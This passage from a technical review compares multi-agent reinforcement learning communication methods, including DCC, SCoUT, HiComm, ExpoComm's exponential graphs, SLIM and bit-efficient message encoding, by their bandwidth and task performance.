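Ma, Luo and Pan (2021), in *Learning Selective Communication for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, objected that this test needs the whole team's observations and actions during training, and a threshold tuned for each problem. Their system, DCC (Decision Causal Communication), uses a simpler test that an agent can run on its own. Robots have to reach their goals on a grid full of obstacles without colliding, and each sees a 9×9 area. A robot erases each neighbour in view from its observation in turn, and contacts that neighbour if the erasure changes the robot's own preferred action.

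A contact takes two transmissions. One robot sends a request containing its own hidden state and its neighbours' positions, and the robot that receives it uses this information to update its own state and sends the result back. Ma and colleagues count a request and its reply as one communication. They compared DCC with a version that always sends requests to the two nearest robots.

| Robots and map | DCC, exchanges per episode | Two nearest, exchanges per episode |
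|---|---|---|
| 16 robots, 40×40 | 60 | 959 |
| 64 robots, 40×40 | 1,811 | 19,490 |
| 64 robots, 80×80 | 562 | 8,781 |
| 128 robots, 80×80 | 2,916 | 36,560 |

On the crowded 40×40 map, this is about one request per robot every five steps. DCC also solved clearly more of the crowded maps than the version with a fixed choice, so the nearest robots aren't always the ones that matter. However, DCC needs more computation, because a robot has to evaluate its observation once more for every neighbour in view.

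I2C and DCC both test whether a teammate affects the agent's decision, as a proxy for whether the teammate's message would. This works in traffic, where the useful information is mostly about the teammate itself. It works less well in a search, where a teammate may know where the target is without being in anyone's way, and a DCC robot can't contact anyone outside its view. Erasing neighbours one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If two robots both block the same cell, removing either one leaves it blocked, so the preferred action stays the same and the deciding robot contacts neither.

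### Groups that guide the choice of recipient

*SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to pick a recipient directly. Each agent has a recurrent network, which gives it memory, with three separate outputs. One selects the action in the environment, one decides whether to send a message, and one scores each of the $N$ agents as a possible recipient. Each message consists of 96 numbers and goes to one recipient, which can use it from the next step. Over point-to-point links, a team of 100 therefore sends at most 9,600 numbers per step, compared with 950,400 if every agent broadcast its message to the other 99.

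With one recipient at most, ten agents still have $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, patterns to choose from. SCoUT narrows the search during training by sorting the agents into $M$ soft groups, where each agent can belong partly to several. Every 10 steps, it compares a description of each agent with $M$ learned reference vectors, adds some random noise, and turns the results into weights $Y_{ig}$ that add up to one for each agent. Two agents with similar weights have a high affinity:

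$$G_{ij} = \sum_{g=1}^{M} Y_{ig} Y_{jg}.$$

SCoUT adds the logarithm of this affinity to agent $i$'s own score $\phi_{ij}$ for each recipient, so the probability of choosing agent $j$ is proportional to

$$e^{\phi_{ij}}\,(G_{ij} + \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every recipient possible. Take two groups and an agent with weights (0.9, 0.1). Its affinity is 0.74 with a teammate at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with one at (0.1, 0.9). If its own scores for them are equal, it picks the first teammate about four times as often. A score advantage of 1.4 for the other teammate cancels this out, so the groups influence the choice without dictating it.

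The influence grows during training. At the start, the weights are nearly equal across groups, so all pairs have about the same affinity. Vora and colleagues then gradually sharpen the weights. Keeping the groups fixed for 10 steps lets agents interact with the same likely partners long enough to learn whether talking to them helps.

The send output learns from the difference a message makes to the recipient's predicted value. The recipient output learns from how useful the chosen recipient is predicted to be, compared with the average candidate. The groups learn partly from the same predictions, which pull useful partners into the same group, and a penalty keeps the groups roughly equal in size. These signals use information about the whole environment, so they are used only in training. Trained agents run without the grouping module, so the recipient output must learn the module's preferences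 during training.

Agents seem to keep their messages within their own group in part. Vora and colleagues found that with 100 agents in the Battle game, 41% of messages stayed within a group, against 10% if agents had chosen recipients at random. With 100 agents in a pursuit game, the share was 40% against 5%. Across nine settings it ranged from 24% to 49%, so most messages still left the group. The random figures assume groups of equal size, and uneven groups would raise them. The recipient output also includes an entry for the sender, so a message that an agent addressed to itself would count as staying in the group.

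The pursuit game also tests what the groups contribute. In this game, which is not MAgent's Adversarial Pursuit, agents catch a randomly moving evader by occupying all the free cells next to it, which takes four agents in the open. The figures are the percentage of evaders caught.

| Pursuers | SCoUT | SCoUT without groups | Relay network (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 57 | 86 |
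| 40 | 93 | 10 | 58 |
| 60 | 89 | 14 | 62 |
| 80 | 90 | 37 | 72 |
| 100 | 88 | 41 | 69 |

Removing the groups hurts performance badly, but it also disables SCoUT's critic, which estimates value group by group. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of choosing worse recipients from that of a worse training signal. It also doesn't include a team that sends no messages, so it doesn't measure how much communication itself helps in this game.

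The designer has to choose the number of groups and how long they last. Vora and colleagues tried 16 combinations in each of two games with 40 and 64 agents per team. Eight groups lasting 10 steps did best in both. In Battle, four groups did worst at every duration, while the pursuit game was less sensitive. SCoUT does not penalize sending, so only the limit of one recipient guarantees a saving in bandwidth. Vora and colleagues leave explicit communication budgets to future work.

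### Whom to ask

In *HiComm*, the receiver chooses both the topic (a group of objects) and the teammate to ask, because it knows what it can't see, whereas a sender would have to guess. It computes a query, a short vector of numbers, from its observation and a map of the objects it can currently see. To make the two choices, it compares the query with a learned vector for each group, then with one for each teammate on the chosen topic. The teammate receives the query and the topic, and matches the query against the objects it can see in that group to choose one. Its reply contains that object's features, copied directly from its own observation, and its position in the list of objects.

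Choosing step by step reduces the number of outputs an agent needs. In the cyberattack task below, a network has nine groups (subnets) of 16 computers each, and an attacker has five teammates. Choosing a subnet, a teammate and a computer in turn takes 9 + 5 + 16 = 30 outputs, while a single choice over all combinations would take 720. Each choice selects one option when the agents run, but training passes gradients through a smoothed version, so agents can learn the query and all three choices from the task reward. An extra training objective steers agents towards entries where the teammate's observation has larger values than their own.

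*HiComm*'s experiments cover three tasks: a cyberattack in which six agents break into a simulated company network against a fixed, pretrained defence, five-unit SMACv2 battles, and a football counterattack with three learning players. The comparison includes two recent designs, CACOM and T2MAC. In CACOM, each agent broadcasts a short summary and then writes a separate message for each receiver. In T2MAC, agents send messages to selected teammates, and the receiver weighs them by how informative they are. The table gives the reward and, in brackets, kilobytes per receiver per episode, for training with MAPPO, an algorithm whose value estimate uses information from the whole team.

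| Method | Cyberattack | SMACv2, Protoss units | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 990 (0) | 14.8 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| CACOM | 1,692 (37) | 16.0 (47) | 0.83 (21) |
| T2MAC | 1,554 (134) | 15.6 (169) | 0.85 (137) |
| HiComm | 1,941 (8) | 16.7 (11) | 0.86 (14) |
| Every agent gets all observations | 2,110 (8,421) | 17.4 (244) | 0.89 (382) |

HiComm had the highest reward of the three communication methods in nine of ten comparisons across two training algorithms. The exception was the cyberattack task under IPPO, an algorithm in which each agent has its own value estimate. In that comparison, T2MAC scored 1,623 and HiComm scored 1,527.

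The football result is weak because each method played only 32 matches. Under MAPPO, win rates ranged from 59% with no messages to 69% with all observations, a difference of three matches. HiComm and T2MAC tied at 66%. The cyberattack reward was nearly double that of silent agents, but the most damaging attacks succeeded only slightly more often, 246 times versus 232 over 100 episodes, so most of the gain came from smaller disruptions. The SMACv2 evidence is stronger because HiComm beat both rivals for all three unit types.

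The bandwidth figures in *HiComm* appear to leave out the queries. *HiComm* defines bandwidth as the payload per step times the length of the episode, and describes the payload as the returned object's position and features. In football, that is 2 + 7 = 9 numbers. At 4 bytes each over 400 steps, they take up 14.4 KB, which is already slightly more than the reported 14.0 KB without counting any queries.

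This matters most in football, where HiComm uses only a little less bandwidth than CACOM. A query of four numbers, plus the topic, would push HiComm's traffic slightly above CACOM's 21 KB. In the SMACv2 battles in the table, the query could grow to roughly 35 numbers before HiComm lost its advantage over CACOM. The claim that HiComm uses less bandwidth than T2MAC is safer, since T2MAC's traffic is 10 to 17 times the size of HiComm's replies in these three tasks.

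Ablation tests support returning raw observations. In the cyberattack task under MAPPO, passing the chosen entry through a small learned encoder cut the reward from 1,941 to 1,544. Replacing the three steps with a version where the teammate picks group and object together cut the reward to 690, below the score of silent agents. Under IPPO, the same replacement cut the reward only from 1,527 to 1,381. This version also takes the choice of topic away from the receiver, which may explain the loss as much as the larger set of options does.

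HiComm depends on observations that divide into groups of similar objects, which a camera image, for example, doesn't provide. The receiver also picks a teammate without knowing what that teammate can currently see, so it can send its only request of the step to an agent that sees nothing in the chosen group.

### Graphs learned in training

A designer can train one network to choose the communication links for the whole team instead of leaving the choice to each agent. MAGIC, which Niu, Paleja and Gombolay published in 2021, has a scheduler that turns all the agents' encoded observations into a graph showing who sends to whom. A second network then combines the messages along those links, using receiver attention. The graph changes with the situation, and both networks learn from the task reward. In deployment, however, some unit has to collect every agent's encoding before it can decide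 who should send to whom. Counting only the links in the resulting graph would miss this traffic.

CommFormer (2024) learns a single communication graph. It represents the links as a table with one entry for each pair of agents and trains the table by gradient descent along with the rest of the network. The graph stays fixed after training, so the agents need no scheduler, requests or gates, and the designer knows in advance how much they will transmit.

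The drawback is that the links can't change in response to events. Canesse and colleagues left the sparse version of CommFormer out of their Traffic Junction tests for this reason. A link between two cars is useful only while both are approaching the same crossing, and on the next trip each car may need to hear from a different one. A fixed graph is better suited to teams with stable roles, such as a scout that always reports to the same partner. The table also has no entries for agents that weren't present in training, so a larger team would need a new table.

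## Relaying messages through a fixed sparse network

Like CommFormer's graph, a relay network keeps the same links throughout, but the designer sets them by a rule before training starts. Each agent receives messages from only a few others, combines them with what it already knows, and passes the result on, so information crosses the team in a few steps.

Li and colleagues judge such a network by its number of links and its diameter. The number of links is the number of sender-recipient pairs in use at one step, which determines the traffic on point-to-point connections. The diameter is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents that are farthest apart. If messages cross one link per step, the diameter is also the maximum number of steps information needs to get from one agent to another.

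A sparse network usually has a large diameter. If each agent sends only to the next one in a ring, a team of $N$ agents needs only $N$ links, but information takes $N-1$ steps to reach everyone. The exponential graph needs far fewer steps with the same number of links.

| Network of 100 agents | Links per step | Steps to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | 99 |
| Exponential graph, one-peer | 100 | 7 |
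| Exponential graph, static | 700 | 5 |
| Broadcast | 9,900 | 1 |

### The exponential graph

Exponential graphs come from training large neural networks on many computers, which repeatedly average their copies of the model. Ying, Yuan and colleagues analysed them for that purpose in *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (2021). Li and colleagues' system, ExpoComm, uses them to connect agents.

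The designer numbers the agents from 0 to $N-1$ in any order and places them on a ring. In the static form, each agent sends at every step to the agents that are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead of it, up to the largest power of two below $N$. With eight agents, agent 0 sends to agents 1, 2 and 4, and agent 6 sends to agents 7, 0 and 2. Each agent therefore has $K = \lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ recipients. In the one-peer form, each agent cycles through these links, using one per step, so $K = 1$.

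Suppose agent 0 in a one-peer team of eight has seen something important:

1. With a hop of 1, agent 0 tells agent 1. Two agents now know.
2. With a hop of 2, agent 0 tells agent 2 and agent 1 tells agent 3. Four know.
3. With a hop of 4, agents 0 to 3 tell agents 4 to 7. All eight know.

The observations of the other seven agents spread in the same three steps, and the team makes 24 transmissions in total. Broadcast does this in one step with 56 transmissions. If each agent sends to one recipient per step, no schedule can be faster than the one-peer graph, because the number of agents that have a given observation can at most double at each step.

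Li and colleagues' formula for the one-peer graph contains an error. It cycles through $\lfloor \log_2(N-1) \rfloor$ hops, which is two for a team of eight, so it alternates hops of 1 and 2 and never uses the hop of 4. Information would then take five steps to reach the whole team, reaching 2, 4, 5, 7 and then 8 agents. With 100 agents, the formula omits the hop of 64, and a message that starts with a hop of 1 needs 12 steps instead of 7. The error is probably only in the formula, because their drawing of the eight-agent graph has three phases. Ying and colleagues give the correct cycle length, $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$.

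Li and colleagues also give the diameter of both forms as $\lceil \log_2(N-1) \rceil$. For the one-peer graph with the corrected cycle, this is right unless $N$ is one more than a power of two. A team of 9 needs four steps instead of three, because three doublings reach only eight agents. The formula is also one step short for teams of 17, 33 and 65, but none of their own team sizes is affected. For the static graph, the formula is an upper limit that is exact when $N$ is a power of two. In other teams, a message can sometimes take a shortcut around the ring, so 100 agents need only five steps instead of seven.

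In the one-peer graph, each agent can repeatedly replace its number with the mean of its own and the one it receives. Ying and colleagues proved that if the number of agents, $N$, is a power of two, every agent then has the exact team average after $\log_2 N$ steps. The static graph uses more links but only approaches the average. With the static graph and eight agents, up to an eighth of the original disagreement can remain after three steps.

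When the team size is not a power of two, some agents count twice in the average. With six agents and hops of 1, 2 and 4, eight routes lead to each agent, so its own number and its predecessor's each get a weight of 1/4, and the other four each get 1/8. Of the team sizes that Li and colleagues trained, only 64 is a power of two. ExpoComm combines messages with a learned network instead of a plain mean, so it may be able to correct for the uneven weights.

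### Why relaying needs memory and an extra objective

In the example with eight agents, agent 7 learns the news from agent 3, which got it from agent 1. If agents wrote each message from their current observation alone, the news would stop at agent 0's direct recipients. ExpoComm therefore computes an agent's message from its history, its own previous message and the messages sent to it at the previous step:

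$$m_i^t = g\big(h_i^t,\; m_i^{t-1},\; \{m_j^{t-1}\}_{j \to i}\big).$$

In the one-peer form, $g$ is a recurrent network, and in the static form, where several messages arrive together, it is an attention block. *Towards Generalizability of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Graphs with Recurrent Message Passing* (2024) uses a similar loop for agents that move on a graph. The nodes keep their state between environment steps, so information continues to spread from where it had reached in the previous step.

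Memory makes relaying possible, but the task reward gives agents little reason to do it well. An agent has to pass on information that may be useless to itself, and any benefit appears several steps later in another agent's action. Li and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss that trains every message to reflect the state of the whole environment. In the MAgent games, a small extra network $f$ tries to reconstruct the global state $s^t$ from each agent's message, and the total loss is

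$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.1 \,\lVert s^t - f(m_i^t) \rVert^2.$$

The designer discards $f$ after training.

In the infrastructure tasks, the global state is a long list of all the observations, which makes it a poor target. The loss instead pulls together messages that different agents send at the same step, and pushes apart messages sent more steps apart than the network's diameter. This is a weaker guide because agents could satisfy it by all sending the time, which is part of their observations in these tasks. Only the task reward pushes them to send something more useful.

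Li and colleagues removed the memory and the auxiliary loss one at a time. Without memory, performance dropped, especially in Adversarial Pursuit, where events at one step depend strongly on earlier ones. Without the auxiliary loss, messages could hurt performance more than they helped. These tests support both components but don't test the exponential graph itself. Their comparison with random networks of the same density, which keep both components, is a better test of the graph, and on some infrastructure tasks the random networks did about as well.

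### Late messages and arbitrary partners

In a one-peer team of 100, information from the farthest agent is seven steps old when it arrives, which is too late for a car about to enter a junction. Even in the infrastructure tasks, where components wear out gradually, an episode lasts only 20 to 30 steps. Wittner names this delay as a drawback of sparse communication graphs in general.

Extra rounds of messages within one time step shorten the delay. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) reports respectable results in StarCraft battles with one round and better ones with more. But each agent there was linked to about half the team on average, so information needed fewer hops to spread than it would in an exponential graph.

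The pattern also doesn't depend on which agents need each other's messages. An agent's place on the ring is arbitrary, so a teammate fighting beside it may be several relays away while its direct link leads to an agent on the other side of the map. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt performance when particular agents need targeted messages. The arbitrary partners may be one reason the relay network did worse than SCoUT in the pursuit game that Vora and colleagues ran.

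Simpler fixed patterns have similar problems. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents linked in a star, a line or a ring often did worse in larger systems than agents organised in a learned hierarchy, although the same information was available across the team. Linking every agent to every other agent could make training unstable.

The physical channel also matters. Ying and colleagues analyse only data centres, where the designer controls every connection, and explicitly exclude wireless networks. A drone 64 places along the ring may be out of radio range. If all the drones are in range of one another, the one-peer graph saves no transmissions compared with a broadcast.

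### Optimising the graph

Powers of two are a convenient choice of hop lengths, but other lengths can give a smaller diameter. *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies* (Luo and Shao, 2026) presents CayleyTopo, a system that searches for the hop lengths. It keeps the ring, and all agents still use the same hops in both directions. A small reinforcement learning program picks the hops one at a time, and its main reward is for a small diameter.

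One comparison used networks of 1,024 agents with seven hop lengths each, so every agent had 14 neighbours. In each round, every informed agent tried to pass a message to all its neighbours, and each attempt succeeded with probability 0.75. CayleyTopo reached 90% of the agents in 17.8 rounds, against 33.3 for the exponential graph, with about half the transmissions. At random link failure rates of 30% to 70%, CayleyTopo was about 40% faster.

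The exponential graph was at a disadvantage because it had only seven hop lengths, and 1,024 agents need ten. Its longest hop was 64, so an agent halfway round the ring was eight hops away. The comparison suggests that, under a tight limit on neighbours, CayleyTopo's connections work better than hops of the first few powers of two.

The absolute figures don't fit the process that Luo and Shao describe. Even with seven hop lengths, no agent is more than 11 links from another, and a link takes 1.3 rounds on average, so a message should reach the farthest agent in about 15 rounds. Their broadcast network failed to inform everyone in 120 rounds, although a fully connected network should inform about three quarters of the team in the first round. The simulation probably includes congestion or some other limit missing from their description. They also trained no agents, so they didn't test whether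 faster spreading improves a team's score.

### Choosing among the fixed links

A team can also keep the exponential graph and learn which of its links to use. *Sparse Topology-Aware Pairwise Scoring for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called SOPS, which scores each link based on the hidden states of the two agents and the length of the hop. An agent sends only over links with a positive score. Each agent has $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ possible recipients instead of $N-1$, so a team of 100 has 700 links to score instead of 9,900.

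SOPS outscored both forms of ExpoComm in tests by Deng and colleagues, though its lead on the infrastructure tasks was smaller than the spread between runs. In a 42-agent Battle game, they replaced the learned scores with a rule that picked the nearest two, three or four of the possible recipients. With two or three, the win rate swung up and down late in training. With four, it was steadier, but the agents learned slowly and finished below SOPS.

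SOPS would probably transmit more than its message count indicates, because the sender needs the recipient's hidden state to compute the score. In training, a central program has all the hidden states, but a deployed agent would have to receive them from every possible recipient before deciding whether to send a message. Those transmissions could use as much bandwidth as the messages SOPS avoids.

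### Letting agents speak in order

In an exponential graph, all agents send at the same moment. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, instead learned a graph with one-way links and no loops, so messages flow from earlier agents to later ones within a single time step. Earlier agents share their observations and chosen actions, which later agents take into account before they act. The links are learned rather than fixed, but the network still relays messages and shows when the order of relaying matters.

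The tests used five agents on a 10×10 grid, first in Predator-Prey with identical agents and then in a version where agents have different roles. Messages are totaled per episode, and a message sent to several agents is counted once for each recipient. HetNet is an earlier design for teams with mixed roles.

| Method | Identical agents: steps | Messages | Different roles: steps | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
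| IC3Net | 25.6 | 343 | 52.6 | 842 |
| MAGIC | 13.5 | 331 | 38.8 | 1,257 |
| HetNet | 14.3 | 249 | 25.9 | 435 |
| Ordered one-way links | 16.3 | 98 | 20.4 | 138 |

The ordered network used by far the fewest messages in both tasks. It was also the fastest when roles differed, but with identical agents MAGIC and HetNet finished sooner. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of speaking but kept the same number of links, identical agents did about as well as before, while teams with different roles got much slower. An arbitrary place on a ring may therefore do little harm in a team of interchangeable agents and much more in one where some agents depend on what others find. Speaking in order also adds a delay, because the last agents can't act until the earlier ones have finished. The test had five agents, so it doesn't show how long that wait becomes in a team of 100.

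## What each method costs in bandwidth

### The same messages on two channels

How much bandwidth a team saves by sending fewer messages depends on its channel. With 20 agents and messages of 64 numbers each, all-to-all broadcast over point-to-point links takes 20 × 19 × 64 = 24,320 numbers per step. If each agent messages only one teammate, the team sends 20 × 64 = 1,280 numbers per step. Each message also carries a 5-bit address to identify the recipient among 19 teammates, which adds about a quarter of one per cent to the 2,048 bits that 64 numbers take up at the usual 32 bits each.

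On a shared radio channel, with all the agents in range of one another, broadcast also requires sending 1,280 numbers, because each agent transmits its message once and all the others receive it. Choosing a recipient therefore doesn't reduce the traffic, so selective methods send less than broadcast only if they keep some agents silent.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the designs described so far. It gives the numbers that a team of 20 sends per step.

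| Method | Point-to-point links | Shared radio |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, with or without receiver attention | 24,320 | 1,280 |
| Gates, with half the agents silent | 12,160 | 640 |
| Scheduler, with 3 agents broadcasting | 3,648 | 192 |
| Static exponential graph, 5 recipients each | 6,400 | 1,280 |
| One recipient each | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Broadcast of 8 numbers instead of 64 | 3,040 | 160 |

These figures count only message contents, so they exclude TarMAC's signatures, for example. In systems such as HiComm, receivers ask for messages, and these requests also use bandwidth. If each of the 20 agents sent a 16-number request and got a 64-number reply, the team would send 1,600 numbers on either channel, more than a full broadcast takes over radio. HiComm saves bandwidth because its replies are very short.

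Over point-to-point links, a team of 100 agents sends 9,900 messages per step under broadcast, 700 in the static exponential graph and 100 when each agent messages one recipient. Increasing the team from 20 to 100 agents multiplies broadcast traffic by 26 and one-recipient traffic by 5. Over radio, a team of 100 makes 100 transmissions per step in all three arrangements.

### A common budget

Canesse and colleagues compare methods under the normalised bandwidth $\beta$, a budget that limits three quantities together:

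$$\sigma \times r \times d \le \beta.$$

Bandwidth is $\beta = \sigma r d$, where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that an agent transmits to, $r$ is the number of rounds per step and $d$ is the length of a message. A dense broadcast of 64 numbers in one round needs $\beta = 1 \times 1 \times 64 = 64$. A sparse design with half the links and twice the rounds also needs $0.5 \times 2 \times 64 = 64$. Cutting links reduces bandwidth only if extra rounds don't cancel the reduction.

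Because the budget is divided by the size of the team, the channel capacity that a fixed $\beta$ allows grows with the team. At $\beta = 64$, each agent in a densely linked team sends 1,216 numbers per step over point-to-point links if the team has 20 agents, and 6,336 if it has 100. The budget also doesn't suit radio, where $\sigma$ has no effect on the traffic, because it counts a saving that a sparse method wouldn't make.

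An agent that sends 64 numbers to one of its 19 teammates uses an average of about 3.4 numbers per teammate. With the same budget, a broadcasting agent can send a message of only three numbers. Whether a team can still play well with messages that short depends on how its agents produce and use them.

### SLIM: short messages to everyone

Because CommNet uses one vector for both the message and the policy, its agents must choose their actions from a single number at $\beta = 1$. SLIM (Subdivided Lightweight Inter-agent Messaging) uses separate vectors. An encoder turns the agent's observation into an internal vector, which goes to the policy at full size. A smaller network compresses a copy to $d$ numbers, which the agent broadcasts. Each receiver combines the messages by attention, and its policy uses the result together with its own full vector. SLIM agents use the messages in the same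 step, whereas TarMAC agents use them one step later.

In tasks where old observations matter, such as searching for stationary prey, each agent also caches every message so far, labeled by sender and time step, and attends over the whole cache. This adds no traffic, because the agents store only messages they have already exchanged, but the cache grows with the length of the episode.

Canesse and colleagues trained SLIM and four earlier systems at seven budgets, doubling $\beta$ from 1 to 64, with four random seeds for each combination. The scores at $\beta = 64$ are below. Predator-Prey scores are step counts, so lower is better. Traffic Junction scores are the percentage of successful episodes, and Navigation scores are the reward with four agents.

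| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium | 24.8 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Traffic Junction, easy | 31.2 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.3 |
| Traffic Junction, medium | 77.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Navigation | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | failed to train | 0.81 |

SLIM had the best average on every task, though CommFormer came close on three of them. Some of the other scores look too low. CommNet scored 31% on the easy junction and 77% on the medium one, but Singh and colleagues had reported 93% for CommNet on the easy map. Its score on the easy junction had a standard deviation of 19 points across the four seeds, so one or two failed training runs may explain much of the gap.

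As the budget shrank, CommFormer got much worse. CommNet and IC3Net either scored low throughout or collapsed quickly, and so did TarMAC, except in Navigation, where it was steadier. SLIM's performance fell only a little, mostly in Traffic Junction at the smallest budgets. In medium Predator-Prey, SLIM took 13.1 steps at $\beta = 8$ and 12.6 at $\beta = 64$, and it did better with 8 numbers than any other system did with 64.

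Part of that lead comes from the cache. Without it, SLIM took 14.3 steps at $\beta = 8$, about the same as CommFormer at $\beta = 64$. Removing the cache also lowered the reward in SHAPES, a task where agents search a picture for coloured shapes. At the smallest budgets in Predator-Prey, the cache stopped helping. Canesse and colleagues suspect that so few numbers can't encode a location, a time and a sender separately.

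Another Navigation test used 20 agents and an unstated budget. SLIM scored 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02. TarMAC was the only rival, chosen because it had been the strongest with four agents. Its near-zero score suggests that it failed to train at this size, possibly because of its one-step delay, a softmax spread over more teammates, or something else. The result shows that SLIM's design can handle 20 agents, but it doesn't measure the value of short messages.

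The evidence for shrinking messages instead of cutting links comes mainly from comparing SLIM with the sparse version of CommFormer, which keeps half the links and uses two rounds. The sparse version's scores were lower and varied more. But it was the only system in the study that cut links, and its fixed graph kept it out of the Traffic Junction tests. IC3Net's gate stayed open, so it saved no bandwidth. The study didn't include a scheduler such as SchedNet, a gate with a penalty for sending such as ETCNet, or any system that picks recipients as events unfold. The results therefore show that short broadcast messages can beat a fixed sparse graph, but not that they beat good selective messaging. Canesse and colleagues see shorter messages and fewer links as complementary, since an agent could send short messages to few recipients.

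$\beta$ leaves out packet headers, among other things, and headers alone can change which method uses less bandwidth. Suppose each of 20 agents broadcasts a single 4-byte number over point-to-point links. The team sends 380 messages, or 1,520 bytes. If each agent instead sends 64 such numbers to one recipient, the team sends 5,120 bytes. The standard internet protocols IPv4 and UDP add 28 bytes of headers to each packet, which raises the totals to 12,160 bytes for the broadcast and 5,680 for the addressed messages.

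### Compressing the message

When a message can hold only a few numbers, training determines what they carry. Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that those numbers should be chosen to help the team with its task rather than to let the receiver reconstruct the sender's data exactly.

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put this into practice by charging for information. In their system, BVME, each number in a message is a random draw from a normal distribution with a learned mean $\mu_k$ and spread $s_k$. Training adds a penalty for straying from a distribution with mean zero and spread $s_0$, which carries no information:

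$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac{s_k^2+\mu_k^2}{s_0^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{s_0^2}{s_k^2}\right).$$

The penalty on a number with a mean of 5 and a spread of 1 is 12.5 if $s_0$ is 1, and about 1,297 if $s_0$ is 0.1. Training therefore pushes a number towards zero unless its content raises the reward enough to outweigh the penalty.

The setting $s_0$ does not by itself control how much each number can carry, although Duan and colleagues treat it as if it does. An agent could make both $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ ten times smaller and send the same information for the same penalty of 12.5, because the receiver can learn to scale the message back up. The researchers' minimum of 0.01 for the spread limits this rescaling, and it matters in their tests, where $s_0$ was between 0.005 and 0.02.

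BVME was added to GACG, a system that learns a sparse graph of links between agents, and tested in two StarCraft battles. One was between equal teams of eight, and the other had eight marines against nine. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds, and message length as a share of the length of an agent's observation.

| System | Message length | Eight against eight | Eight against nine |
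|---|---|---|---|
| GACG | 30% | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| BVME | 10% | 86.8 | 78.3 |
| BVME | 7.5% | 87.3 | 80.2 |
| BVME | 5% | 91.6 | 84.1 |

BVME's win rate was about five points higher than GACG's, with messages a sixth as long. However, changing $s_0$ and the penalty weight moved BVME's win rate by 7 points in one battle and 10 in the other, so the gain is no larger than the effect of tuning. At equal message lengths, BVME's advantage was clearest at 5% and below. In the eight-against-nine battle, GACG learned slightly better at 12.5% and 15%.

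BVME also helped much less on a dense graph, where every agent was linked to every other. It raised the win rate from 80% to 82% in one battle and not at all in the other. Duan and colleagues explain that with many links, an agent can get what it needs by combining several compressed messages, whereas in a sparse graph each message matters more.

The saving applies to only part of the traffic. BVME adds its noise and penalty to the vector an agent has after combining its neighbours' messages, and the stated message length is the width of this last layer. If agents exchange messages in several rounds, the earlier rounds can use longer vectors. GACG also computes the links from all agents' current observations, so a deployed team would have to gather those first, as with MAGIC.

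### Learning how many bits to send

A team can also use fewer bits for each number. This is harder to train, because rounding a number to a short code blocks the gradient that tells the sender how to improve. DIAL got round this for one-bit messages by training with noise and rounding only in use. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, use a method called DDCL (Differentiable Discrete Communication Learning), which rounds in training as well. To send a number $z$, the sender adds a random number $\varepsilon$ between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$, rounds to a whole number of steps of size $\delta$, and transmits the whole number $m$. The receiver generates the same $\varepsilon$ and subtracts it:

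$$m = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{z+\varepsilon}{\delta}\right), \qquad \hat z = \delta m - \varepsilon.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $z = 0.73$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the sender transmits 8 and the receiver recovers $0.8 - 0.03 = 0.77$. Kapoor and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered value is spread evenly between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$, whatever $z$ is. For training, the channel therefore only adds noise, and the gradient passes through unchanged.

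Small whole numbers get short codes, and zero can mean sending nothing at all. The training objective charges each number

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right),$$

which is an estimate of its length in bits. For $z = 0.73$, this is about 4 bits instead of 32. An agent can thus learn to use more bits when precision matters and none when it has nothing to report.

In a small test, a speaker told a listener which of six cells on an 8×8 grid was the goal. One cell was the goal 51.5% of the time and another only 0.3%. The listener always reached the goal, and the speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common cell and 16 for the rarest. An average below one bit is possible because the listener also learns something when no message comes. Overall, the code averaged 4.75 bits, far above the theoretical minimum of 1.81, and a designer who knew the six cells could have numbered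 them with 3 bits each. The rarest goal came up in only 52 training episodes, too few for the speaker to find a short code for it. Doubling the penalty on bits cut traffic to a few bits, but the listener then reached the goal only 55% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues then added DDCL to four existing systems and to a plain transformer, a general-purpose attention network with no specialised communication design. They compared each with its original version, which sent 32-bit numbers. In the selected results below, the change in success rate is relative to the original, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

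| Task | System | Traffic reduced by a factor of | Change in success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, hard | IC3Net | 37 | +6.0 (0.1 to 13.4) |
| Traffic Junction, hard | TarMAC | 12 | −5.8 (−10.7 to −0.6) |
| Traffic Junction, hard | Transformer | 182,000 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| Predator-Prey, hard | TarMAC | 17 | +49.9 (−3.2 to 98.5) |
| Predator-Prey, hard | Transformer | 7,600 | −9.7 (−11.7 to −8.4) |
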